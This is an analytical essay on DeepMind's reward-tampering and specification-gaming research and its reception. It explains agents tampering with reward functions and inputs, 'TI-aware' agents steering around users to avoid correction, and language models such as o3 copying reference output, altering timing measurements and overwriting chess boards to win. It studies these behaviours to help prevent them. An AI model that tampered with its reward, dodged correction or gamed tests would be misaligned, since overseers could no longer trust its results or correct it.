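A reward process has at least two parts. Sensors collect information about the world, and the reward function (RF) turns that information into a number. Everitt and colleagues call interference with the function "reward function tampering" and interference with its input "RF-input tampering".

Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score, which would be reward function tampering. The closest biological case comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains until they forgot to eat and sleep. If the reward function learns from human feedback, an agent can also interfere with the feedback, which the August 2019 preprint treats separately as feedback tampering.

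Everitt and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of input tampering. In one, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. In the other, a factory robot sticks coloured tape around the building, which makes the neural network that evaluates its work classify every box as correctly placed. In both cases, the reward function is the one the designers installed, and it would give the right answer if its input were accurate.

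Specification gaming includes cases where the agent leaves the whole process alone and exploits a badly chosen objective. Preventing tampering does nothing about those.

### Scoring the plan with today's function

A standard RL agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, each under whatever function is in place when the reward arrives. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at step t, Θₜ for the reward function in force at that step, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the reward. At step k, with the last step being m, the agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

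R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

A plan can increase this sum by leading to better states or by leading to a more generous function. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, changes only the second term in each bracket:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The agent still predicts the state of the world at each later step, but it scores every state with the current reward function, Θₖ. Its next actions can't change Θₖ, so it can improve the score only through the states. In the diagram, this removes the path from the action through a later reward function to the reward but leaves the path through the state of the world, so the agent still has a reason to do its task.

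To do this, the agent has to be able to evaluate the reward function on situations that haven't happened, not just observe the rewards it receives.

The August 2019 preprint includes a small example in which a user wants diamonds and an expert has just told the agent so. The agent earns 1 point each time it collects the item named in the latest feedback, and it has two actions left. A search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and a search for a rock always succeeds. The agent can also ask a fool for feedback, and the fool always says "rock".

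| Plan | Score for the standard agent | Score with today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a diamond twice | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Ask the fool, then collect a rock | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The standard agent asks the fool, because the reward function will reward rocks by the time it picks one up. The other agent predicts the same events but scores the rock with the reward function from before the fool spoke. The rock scores 0, so this agent looks for diamonds.

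### Accepting correction

Scoring a plan with the current reward function does not determine what the agent should assume about its own later behaviour. If somebody changes the function, the agent will follow the new one from then on. It might spend the morning carrying rocks to a goal area and the afternoon removing them to make room for diamonds. The preprint calls this time inconsistency, or TI. A "TI-aware" agent accounts for this when planning, and a "TI-unaware" agent does not.

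Suppose an agent's reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, when the user wants diamonds. The short route to the rocks passes the user, who will correct the function, while a longer route avoids the user. Without a correction, the agent could collect five rocks by the short route or four by the longer one.

The unaware agent plans as though it will always collect rocks. It expects five points from the short route and four from the long one, so it takes the short route. The user corrects it, and from then on it collects diamonds. The aware agent predicts that after the correction it will collect diamonds, which are worth nothing under the current reward function. It therefore expects zero points from the short route and takes the long one.

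So the aware agent doesn't inflate its reward, but it does avoid being corrected. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would generally try to preserve their goals in this way. His argument doesn't apply to the unaware agent, which plans as if its later actions will serve its present goal.

Everitt and colleagues show the same differences in a gridworld where some tiles change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard agent's best policy is to make both rewarding and collect everything. An aware agent's is to avoid the tiles and the user and collect rocks. An unaware agent ignores the tiles, walks past the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended. The team reached these results by reasoning about optimal behaviour, without training agents.

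The unaware design isn't always better. An aware agent also protects a good reward function from accidents and strangers, while an unaware agent accepts any change. An unaware agent also has no reason to seek correction or to make sure the user can still provide it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that existing off-policy methods such as Q-learning may be naturally unaware, and that some variants of SARSA, an on-policy method, may be naturally aware. This is consistent with the results from the 2017 off-switch gridworld, where Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm, was indifferent to interruption and A2C, an on-policy one, learned to disable the switch.

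### Agents that learn what the user wants

Two other designs give the agent a reason to welcome feedback. One treats feedback as evidence about the reward function the user has in mind. The agent visits the user as early as it can, and it has no reason to spoil the evidence, since doing so would make it worse at its job. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the user's true preferences and so can't learn this from experience. If the designer tells it to trust the expert and the fool equally, it may consult both and average their answers. An agent eager to learn might also question the user more forcefully than the user would like.

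The other design scores plans using the feedback the agent would have received if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. If the safe policy never goes near the fool, asking the fool changes nothing, and the plan scores 0 as before. The designer doesn't have to specify how far to trust each source, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction because the user wouldn't have made it in the imagined case.

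In the 2021 version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent learns what the user wants in one of these two ways, but it plans as though its learning method will never change. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the method if the learning goes wrong.

### Conditions for the remedy to work

All these conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function. For current-RF optimization, the function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not the output of later reward functions. For aware agents, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise, such an agent might alter its function to see how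 the user reacts, because the reaction could contain useful information.

Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions. They argue that knowing the conditions at least lets a designer check them case by case.

Current-RF optimization also doesn't prevent input tampering, which leaves the reward function unchanged. An agent can't use the same method to judge the future with today's sensors, because the relation between the world and a camera image is too complicated to consult. A reward function is easier to consult because it is usually a program on a nearby computer.

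The preprint adopts Bill Hibbard's proposal, published in 2012, to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Imagine an agent that is meant to move diamonds to a goal area but can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. A reward function based only on the latest image will reward it for doing this. But the agent knows that the pictures haven't moved any diamonds, so a function based on its beliefs will not reward it for them.

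According to the preprint, the agent would gain nothing by tampering with its beliefs so that its later self believes something pleasant, because it chooses its actions by what it currently believes about the future. The more serious difficulty is that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs. In a neural network, these may be unreadable, and their form may change as training continues. If the reward function misreads them, the agent could exploit the errors.

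The 2021 version adds a remedy that works only in theory, using the existence proof from the reward modeling paper. If the reward function depends on everything the agent has observed and done, it can be designed to give reward only when the agent follows a policy known to be correct. In the gridworld, the correct policy is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knew that policy could program it directly.

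### The explainer, the preprint and the article

The explainer appeared alongside the preprint and covered less of the subject. A contributor named Flo summarized it for Shah's newsletter, describing an agent that can change the definition of its reward, the current-RF remedy, and the difference between aware and unaware agents. In a progress review about two years later, the team referred readers to the explainer for a longer summary of current-RF optimization. Neither Flo's summary nor the review mentions taped cameras or agents that learn from fools, although the explainer may have mentioned them.

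| | Explainer, August 2019 | Preprint, August 2019 | *Synthese* article, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Everitt, Kumar, Hutter | Everitt, Hutter | Everitt, Hutter, Kumar, Krakovna |
| Tampering covered | Mainly with the reward function | With the function, the feedback and the inputs | With the function (now including feedback) and the inputs |
| Main term | Incentives | Incentives | Instrumental goals |

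The opening question also changed. In the preprint, it was whether a human user could keep an arbitrarily intelligent RL agent under control. In the article, it is whether people can get arbitrarily capable agents "to do their bidding", which shifts the emphasis to the user's task. "Capable" also replaces "intelligent" elsewhere in the article. In both versions, the next question is whether such agents will always find a short cut to their reward.

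The change in terms from incentives to instrumental goals reflects a change in definition. The preprint relied on the February 2019 definitions, under which an agent could have an incentive to control something it could not affect. In the article, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Carey and colleagues had made this correction between the preprint and the article.

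The article is also more cautious. It states that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, so it says only that standard agents "may" have a goal to tamper. The preprint claimed that none of its agents had an incentive to tamper with their beliefs, but the article says that an aware agent may try to preserve the model it uses to predict the world, even when better data ought to change it. Someone who read only the explainer in 2019 would have learned the central idea but not these later qualifications.

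### The objection from Baba Is You

The explainer illustrated the problem with a gridworld inspired by *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing around the words that spell them out. In DeepMind's version, the agent could make rocks rewarding by moving the word "Reward" down, which the researchers counted as tampering.

Shah disagreed in the newsletter, arguing that anyone who knew *Baba Is You* would consider moving the word a legitimate way to play, so the example showed how fuzzy the idea of "what affects the reward" was. Flo had a related doubt, that current-RF optimization seemed to need a very sharp boundary between changing the reward and changing something in the world that happens to affect it. Flo expected real problems not to have such a boundary.

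On the forum, Everitt answered a similar objection by saying that the boundary was only a tool for analysis. The agent's actions change the environment, and the researchers label one part of it "the reward function" to see which effects they want the agent to use. The algorithm only needs to be able to query the reward function.

That is true of the algorithm, but a designer still has to decide which function it uses. In the *Baba Is You* gridworld, the designer could give the agent the rule as it reads now, "diamonds are rewarding", and the agent would leave the words alone. If the rule were instead "collect whatever the board says is rewarding", the agent would start pushing words. Both are fixed functions that an agent can use to score a plan. If the task is to solve *Baba Is You*, the first would make the agent hopeless at it, because people win by changing the rules.

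The 2021 article defines tampering in a way that accommodates Shah's point. Everitt and colleagues say the user assumes certain conditions will hold, such as the agent not walking round the user to avoid correction. Tampering means influencing the reward function by breaking those conditions. They add that nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards, because it depends on how people interpret part of the environment. Under this definition, moving the word can be tampering in DeepMind's gridworld and good play in the original game. But the designer has to say in advance what the agent should leave alone, which is itself a specification problem.

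### A decade-old idea?

Forum readers mostly had a different objection. One commenter thought the preprint spent many pages on a simple idea that people on LessWrong had discussed "for at least a decade". The commenter allowed that a formal treatment might persuade machine learning researchers to take such ideas seriously, but was struck by two passages. One called it perhaps surprising that a modified RL objective could remove the incentive to tamper, and the other observed that the modification brought RL closer to decision theory. Some researchers had concentrated on decision theory for years because an agent based on it can have stable goals.

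Someone on the authors' side replied that nobody had expected to surprise LessWrong readers, but that "many RL researchers tend to be surprised". The commenter had read "perhaps surprisingly" as a claim that the result was new, and accepted the explanation.

Another reader, Charlie, wrote, "I feel like this same set of problems gets re-solved a lot," and worried that this was a sign of ill health in the field. A third, Steve, said the remedy was the same as one Abram Demski had already described on the forum for the "easy" problem of wireheading, an older name for an agent seizing control of its reward. Everitt agreed, and said that Demski's easy problem was reward function tampering and his hard problem was feedback tampering, but that input tampering didn't fit into Demski's scheme.

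Replying to Charlie about intended readers, Everitt also explained what the paper was meant to contribute. The paper came out of several years' work on whether RL could be made safe at all or whether safe general AI would need another framework. Everitt thought one of its most useful insights was that every tampering problem corresponded to an unwanted path in a diagram, and that nearly every remedy worked by removing that path. The paper also showed which remedy dealt with which problem.

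The critics were right that the central idea was not new. The paper traces current-RF optimization to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for machines that could rewrite their own code, and credits several later versions, including one by Everitt and others in 2016. That 2016 paper had also grouped the assumptions under a single name. The 2021 article states that most of its design principles were already in the literature. Its contribution was to separate the assumptions, show what goes wrong when each fails, and put the remedies into one framework for comparing and combining them. This work is useful and goes beyond the slogan "judge the future by your present goals."

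The authors' defence is plausible but less well supported. They worked among RL researchers, but offered no survey or example to show that those researchers tend to be surprised. Where the work appeared doesn't help their case much. The tampering article was published in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, and *Agent Incentives* in AAAI's track on the philosophy and ethics of AI. An RL researcher was more likely to see the conference paper than the article, but neither appeared where most RL research is published. For that audience, a short post with a picture of a puzzle game may well have been the most accessible version.

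Another forum reader thought that the diagrams became needlessly complicated when they covered several time steps, and that games with one or two steps would have made the same points. Neither side took up this criticism. The worked example with the fool, in an appendix to the preprint, conveys the main difference between the agents with only two actions and no diagram.

### Later uses

The tampering paper's 50 Scopus citations don't show which of its ideas people used. *Agent Incentives* lists papers that apply the diagrams to learning values from people, interrupting agents, cautious agents and reward tampering. Most of those papers share an author with the diagram work or the tampering paper. The exception is work by Koen Holtman, whom the team thanks for feedback. By 2021, other groups could also build the diagrams with an open-source Python library instead of writing their own software.

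The term "tampering" spread more widely than the formalism. *AI Safety 101*, a teaching text posted on the forums, presents reward tampering alongside reward hacking as a concrete example of reward misspecification. This loses one of the distinctions the term was meant to express. Everitt and colleagues had tried to separate tampering from misspecification because an agent can tamper with the process that implements a reward function even when the function itself is perfectly good.

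In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which also removes the link between an action and the later rewards it might corrupt. Ordinary RL reinforces an action if it leads to high reward many steps later. MONA trains each action on an immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks for the future. If a model altered the test that will grade its work in one step and collected a perfect grade in the next, that grade wouldn't reinforce the first step under MONA.

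David Lindner, who also co-wrote the critique of impact penalties, explained to AXRP in June 2025 why the overseer doesn't have to recognize a plan to tamper. Steps that prepare for tampering tend to look strange to people, and if people rate them lower than the alternatives, training won't favour them. Useful steps that people don't understand will also get low ratings, a weakness MONA shares with reward modeling. A current-RF agent still plans far ahead and changes only how it scores the plan, while MONA stops later outcomes from shaping the action at all. In return, MONA doesn't need a reward function that the agent can use to score imagined futures.

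Reward tampering has since become less hypothetical with language models. According to the forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, both OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking during RL training. Reward hacking also includes exploiting ordinary loopholes, so these reports don't show how often a model interfered with the reward process.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites the *Synthese* article for its definition of reward tampering, then describes a different problem. When people train a language model with human feedback, the reward model learns from the language model's own answers. Suppose the language model's best-written answers also mention a certain brand. People choose those answers for their quality, but the reward model learns to favour the brand as well, and further training makes the language model mention it more often. The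 same could happen with political propaganda.

In this case the model has influenced its reward function without trying to increase its reward. This can happen even if the model doesn't know it is in training and nobody has planted bad data. The preprint's closest category is feedback tampering, but its remedies work by removing an agent's incentive to interfere. An agent that evaluated every plan with its current reward function could still produce answers that corrupt the later one, because this kind of interference doesn't require an incentive.

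## April 2020: specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna and eight colleagues took up a wider problem in *Specification gaming*, where reward tampering is one cause among several.

The post appeared on DeepMind's main blog on 21 April 2020, and the forums carried the full text from 6 May. A later export of Krakovna's public spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has a header link to a copy on the Medium blog. The post belongs with the earlier explainers because the same team wrote it, and the team stated its intended audience more clearly than before.

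### Ingenuity or failure

Krakovna and her co-authors begin with examples that don't involve computers. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and even his food turned to gold. A student who earns marks for correct homework can copy the answers and learn nothing. RL agents find similar shortcuts, and whether this matters depends on why someone is training the agent.

Researchers who use Atari games to compare algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can find a way to a high score. A loophole is as good as any other way, and *Specification gaming* calls finding one "a good sign". Finding a loophole is a failure when somebody wants the blocks stacked or the race finished. The team blames the task description for this failure, since the algorithm worked as it should.

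The team uses "task specification" broadly, to cover the reward, any extra rewards along the way and the environment in which the agent trains. When the whole specification matches what the designer wants, a surprising solution is welcome. Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Human experts hadn't expected the move, and it proved pivotal. The team puts Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and a flipped Lego block at the other, but concedes that there is no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

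Some entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* fall near the middle of that spectrum, and watching the agent isn't enough to classify them. In a simulated football game, an agent that was supposed to shoot past the goalkeeper kicked the ball out of play instead. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which gave the agent a clear shot. This might count as good tactics. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent exploited an apparent flaw in the emulator to make a key reappear, though according to the entry this may be an intentional feature of the game.

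Krakovna and her co-authors also argue that a correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Suppose a boat can earn 1,000 points by finishing a race, or 1,200 by circling through a cluster of bonuses, which takes very precise steering. A weak algorithm finishes the race because it never discovers the circle, while a strong one discovers it and never finishes. Researchers therefore have to get better at specifying tasks as agents become more capable.

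The Lego example supports this argument poorly, because flipping a block is easier than stacking it, and a weak algorithm might well find the flip first. The spreadsheet has a better example. An algorithm called Go-Explore reached the treasure room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a particular sequence of actions triggered a bug that let the agent stay indefinitely and collect unlimited points instead of moving on to the next level. An algorithm that couldn't reach the room couldn't have exploited the bug.

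### Correcting the Lego example

The Lego case comes from a 2017 experiment by Popov and others, in which a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one. According to *Specification gaming*, the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it collected that reward by turning the block over instead of stacking it.

A reader called Adam questioned this account in a comment on the forum copy of the DeepMind post. He argued that if more height meant more reward, the robot should have put the red block upside down on the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face further. Krakovna replied that the reward didn't grow with height. The agent received a fixed bonus for grasping the red block while the block's bottom face was more than 3 cm up. The table compares the two rules for an imaginary block 4 cm tall, which the robot is holding in every case.

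| Position of the red block | Height of bottom face | One point per centimetre | Fixed bonus above 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right way up on the table | 0 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 4 cm | 4 | 1 |
| Right way up on the blue block | 4 cm | 4 | 1 |
| Upside down on the blue block | 8 cm | 8 | 1 |

A reward proportional to height favours stacking the block upside down. The fixed bonus is the same for every position except right side up on the table, and turning the block over is the easiest way to get it.

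Krakovna made a note to correct the text, but the versions on DeepMind's site and on the forums still describe a reward for height, while the spreadsheet entry mentions a threshold. The correction also changes what the example illustrates. The post uses the Lego block to illustrate an incomplete description of the finished result, but Krakovna called the bonus a shaping reward, meaning a reward for progress toward the goal. It is probably an example of both.

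### Where the loopholes come from

Shaping rewards help with long tasks, in which an agent might otherwise never reach the end and so never receive a reward. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It could earn more by circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly than by finishing the race.

*Specification gaming* adds that shaping can change the best policy if it isn't "potential-based", without explaining the term. Adam asked for a sentence or two on it. An older case from the spreadsheet makes the idea clear. In 1998 Randlov and Alstrom rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress towards a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to circle the goal in a stable loop. If each lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres further away, at a point per metre, the agent gains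 10 points a lap for ever. Potential-based shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, the bicycle now gains 10 points riding toward the goal and loses 10 riding away from it. A lap therefore earns zero in total, as does any loop, because it ends at the same potential where it began. RL researchers would know this, so the missing explanation at least fits the team's intended audience.

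A designer can also easily leave out a condition when describing the finished result. For the Lego task, a fuller description would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs other programs, had to fix one that sorted lists. The test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program output an empty list. Somebody connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back.

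Human feedback can replace a written description, but an agent can exploit people's mistakes. A simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. A learned reward can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In another entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, researchers trained a classifier on images of a completed task and used its estimate of success as the reward. The robot did not complete the task, but moved its arm in a peculiar way that the classifier scored as certain success. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest correcting such errors with more feedback, an approach similar to the one in the reward modeling agenda.

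Many of the most entertaining examples come from bugs in simulators. One simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An evolved algorithm for landing aircraft created forces so large that the simulation recorded them as zero, and got a perfect score. Krakovna and her co-authors think the underlying problem is an assumption the designer never examined, in these cases about the simulator's physics. This is their answer to the objection that the real world has no simulator bugs. The designer of a system that routes real traffic, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

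The traffic system is hypothetical, but the spreadsheet includes a case with real hardware. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates, to configure a circuit as an oscillator. An oscillator generates its own regular signal, but the algorithm produced a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers. This would have been a stronger answer to a sceptical reader than the traffic example.

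The remaining cause of specification gaming is reward tampering. The traffic system could raise its score by giving people good directions, but also by nudging them towards destinations that were easier to reach. GenProg did something close to tampering when it was scored on matching a file of correct answers. It deleted the file and got the program to output nothing.

Adam found the transition from simulator bugs to tampering rough. The 2019 preprint had distinguished tampering from badly chosen objectives, but the 2020 post groups them together because it counts the objective's physical form, whether a file on a computer or a preference in somebody's head, as part of the specification.

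### From a spreadsheet to an argument

The post draws on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list that Krakovna posted in April 2018 on a personal blog and on the forums. The list began with 30 examples, mostly from earlier collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and readers sent in more through a form. According to a comment under a duplicate forum entry, a number of new submissions came in after a burst of attention. By April 2020 the list had around 60 examples.

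Each entry in the list has a short description and a source, and many have a video. The list includes no theory, but it is persuasive because it is long. People who see one case tend to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole, but that reply sounds less convincing after fifty cases.

The post also explains why the cases belong together. An RL researcher could accept the explanation without feeling accused, because the team praises the algorithm and blames the specification. Krakovna and her co-authors connect the cases to the team's work on reward modeling and agent incentives, and they describe the problem as "far from solved".

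They call these behaviours common, but the list can't show how common they are, because nobody counted the systems that did what their designers wanted. Krakovna also included only behaviours that *Specification gaming examples in AI* calls "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list is much better evidence that gaming takes many forms and that capable designers fail to foresee it.

The post is also mostly about RL, while much of the list isn't. Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures, which were evolved for speed, grew very tall and fell over. GenProg and the accidental radio also came from evolutionary methods. These cases support the team's main claim, though an RL researcher might discount them. If such different search methods all exploit loopholes, the problem probably isn't a flaw in one kind of algorithm.

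A more serious omission is goal misgeneralisation, which Google DeepMind described later, in 2022. Krakovna and her co-authors wrote that if the specification is right, the agent's creativity produces a desirable solution, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the specification is right. The header of the exported spreadsheet links to a separate list of examples of goal misgeneralisation.

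### What forum readers made of it

Krakovna asked for comments on the post at an online AI safety unconference, a meeting where the participants set the programme. She explained that the team had wanted a framing that made sense to both RL and safety researchers, and had received little feedback since the post came out.

John Wentworth, who writes about alignment on the forums, commented under the copy of the DeepMind post that he wasn't sure who it was for. He found the content obvious and thought most LessWrong readers would too, but he said it would be "awesome" for an undergraduate deep learning class whose students had never thought about Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it). Krakovna replied that the post was an introduction for machine learning researchers, meant to connect their perspective with a safety perspective.

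Wentworth also questioned the post's closing list of challenges: capturing the human idea of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the environment, and preventing tampering. Wentworth asked why anything else would be left to solve if a designer fully captured the human idea. Krakovna replied that the designer would still have to implement the reward function under correct assumptions and stop the agent from interfering with it. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't explain why the problem should have these parts and no others. Krakovna said the post wasn't meant to offer a principled breakdown.

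Koen Holtman's criticism was more awkward for the team because it was about the readers they most wanted to reach. Safety researchers could take the post as a call to work on reward design and tampering, but Holtman saw no such call for RL researchers. A diagram in the post has an arrow from "RL algorithm design" to the statement that specification gaming is valid, so an algorithm designer would conclude that their expertise could not help.

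Holtman had identified a drawback of praising the algorithm, but the post does contain one question for algorithm designers. In the passage on simulator bugs, Krakovna and her co-authors ask whether an agent's architecture could correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. The question is one sentence long and does not appear in the diagrams, so it was easy to miss.

People at the unconference agreed on a modest request that RL researchers talk to safety researchers about specification gaming before deploying a system. Krakovna, replying to Holtman, said that in the short term RL researchers should know that aligned agents need more than a good algorithm, and that sufficiently advanced agents need general solutions because fixing loopholes one at a time won't be enough. Later, she said, anyone in a position to deploy an advanced system should look for those solutions and consult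 the safety literature, but neither she nor the unconference gave RL researchers an experiment they could run right away.

At least two well-known RL researchers read the post, since the team thanks Hado van Hasselt and Csaba Szepesvari for feedback on it. Both worked at DeepMind, so this is little evidence about readers elsewhere.

### A bare link and a full copy

Readers of the forum could discuss the post two weeks before its full text appeared there. On 23 April, Fox (2020) posted *DeepMind team on specification gaming*, a link to DeepMind's site with only the title. This entry has a score of 8 and apparently two comments, while the full text of *Specification gaming* has a score of 69 and nine comments.

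The two Alignment Forum scores may not be comparable, because it is unclear whether each one counts the votes of all LessWrong users or only those of Alignment Forum members. A score of 69 against 8 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the full text did eight or nine times as well. Comment counts are easier to compare.

Even so, the count of nine comments overstates the spontaneous response. Krakovna wrote three of them. Holtman, Adam and Wentworth wrote four, and all three mentioned the request for feedback. The other two came from Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, and a reader who "would watch a ten hour video of this". Krakovna's request probably prompted more of the discussion than the full text did.

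In a note under the DeepMind post, Habryka explains that he suggested the full copy to Krakovna because the post seemed a good reference, and he expected people to link to it more often if they could find it on the forums. Even readers who find a reference post obvious can use it to explain the idea to others.

### Beside "reward hacking"

Amodei and colleagues had called this behaviour "reward hacking" in 2016, and Leike and colleagues, including Krakovna, had called it "reward gaming" in 2017. "Specification gaming" fits the spreadsheet better than either, because the spreadsheet includes evolutionary algorithms, which maximize a score but have no reward in the RL sense.

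The post spread largely through people who explain the field to others. *Machine Learning Times*, a trade publication, ran the opening of *Specification gaming*, and Rudner and Toner devoted a section of a brief for policymakers to the term. A University of Illinois lecture in spring 2026, a use close to the one Wentworth had suggested, linked to the post in its slides and used the heading "Reward hacking" in its outline.

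The list has lasted at least as well. One forum reader called its examples a "proof of concept" to use when explaining safety problems. Forum posts were still linking to the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, in July 2026. Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry for it, *specification gaming examples database*, describes it as frequently cited in alignment literature. But a citation of the list alone is no reason to credit the DeepMind post.

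Work on language models uses both terms. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers at Palisade told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the game by default, for example by overwriting the board with a winning position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. The title uses DeepMind's term, but the summary mostly uses "hacking".

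*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* mentions specification gaming only in a footnote, as an alternative name. Google DeepMind's researchers haven't settled on one term. Their 2025 safety approach lists specification gaming, while AXRP introduces their MONA method as a way to address reward hacking. *Eval hacking* treats the terms as one category and criticizes people's inconsistent use of them. A March 2026 forum post is titled "Confusion around the term reward hacking".

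According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older agents usually found loopholes by accident, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose the hack. When OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it copied the reference program's output and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. Later it altered the time measurement. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that o3 tried some form of reward hacking in 1% to 2% of its attempts on two sets of tasks, a kind of rate that the 2020 list could not provide.

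These cases make it harder to blame the specification alone. The scoring rule in the graphics task was faulty, but a model that labels its own method as cheating has information about what the designer wanted. A better rule would close that loophole, but the model would be just as likely to exploit the next one. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) investigated reward tampering in language models, and the 2025 forum post cites it as some evidence that training against easier hacks is not enough. This supports Krakovna's reply to Holtman about general solutions and leaves RL researchers with more to do than the 2020 diagrams suggested.

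Evaluators also have to take loopholes in tests seriously. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that an evaluation measures what it should only if its tasks and scoring functions capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. Krakovna and her co-authors could treat a loophole in an Atari benchmark as unimportant because the benchmark was meant to show whether an algorithm could raise a score. But someone who uses a test to decide whether a model can do a programmer's work needs the model to solve the test's tasks as intended, because copied output is not evidence of programming skill.

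## Who the explainers reached

DeepMind's authors said who at least two of the five explainers were written for, both times in replies to readers. The table compares all five. Its scores and comment counts come from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

| Explainer | Audience the authors named | Forum response | Peer-reviewed outcome | Known uptake elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three areas of safety, September 2018 | None known | 43 points, no comments | None of its own | CSET's policy briefs, Ward's York essay, a 2025 literature review |
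| Reward modeling, November 2018 | None known | 34 points, 12 comments, largely about the paper | None; the paper stayed a preprint | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper cites the paper |
| Side effects, March 2019 | None known | Forum comments had already shaped the experiments | A follow-up paper at NeurIPS 2020 | Workshop slides by Lindner and colleagues |
| Reward tampering, August 2019 | RL researchers new to the safety literature | Several readers called the idea old | *Synthese* article, 2021 | A teaching text and later papers use the term |
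| Specification gaming, April 2020 | Machine learning researchers, especially in RL | 69 points, nine comments | None of its own | A policy brief, a trade publication, a university lecture |

Most of the uptake traceable to a post belongs to the first and last rows, the two explainers without a paper of their own. Citation habits probably account for much of that. The post is the only source to cite for the three areas of safety, but people who credit relative reachability will cite the paper even if they learned the idea on Medium, so the other three posts may have taught just as many people.

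Comment counts are also an imperfect measure of interest in the explainers. The reward modeling entry drew the most comments, but the highest score on Vika's page was for Christiano's explanation of iterated amplification, with 44 points to the entry's 34. Forum readers were more interested in how DeepMind's plan related to Christiano's than in the explainer.

### How the posts departed from the research

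The reward modeling post stayed closest to its paper and repeated the definition of the agent alignment problem word for word. RL researchers needed little explanation of the paper. The abstract of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* begins with the lack of suitable reward functions for real-world problems, a difficulty familiar to anyone who had tried to train a robot.

The tampering post seems to have covered less than its preprint, concentrating on agents that change their reward function. The side-effects post covered more than either of its papers, because it treated DeepMind's penalty and Turner's as different combinations of the same design choices. *Specification gaming* went furthest beyond existing research, building a general argument from a list of cases that had no theory. The September 2018 post replaced the gridworlds' formal test with three categories that readers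 have to apply by judgement.

All five posts simplify the research, which kept changing after they appeared. In the side-effects post, the team preferred the stepwise baseline, which it gave up the following year. The tampering post came out a few months before Carey and colleagues corrected the definition of "incentive" used in the preprint. Krakovna corrected the Lego example in a forum comment, but the copies on DeepMind's site and the forums still have the uncorrected version.

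Forum readers could follow these changes because the authors discussed many of them there. An RL researcher who read one post and moved on would have known only the earlier version, unless the team added a note to the Medium page. RL researchers were the readers the team most wanted to reach, but they were also the most likely to end up with an outdated account.

### Citations of posts and papers

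Scopus had recorded 50 citations of the tampering paper by April 2026. It mainly indexes journals, books and conference proceedings, so a Medium post does not get a regular entry. A post can still appear in the bibliographies of other works, but different authors may cite it differently.

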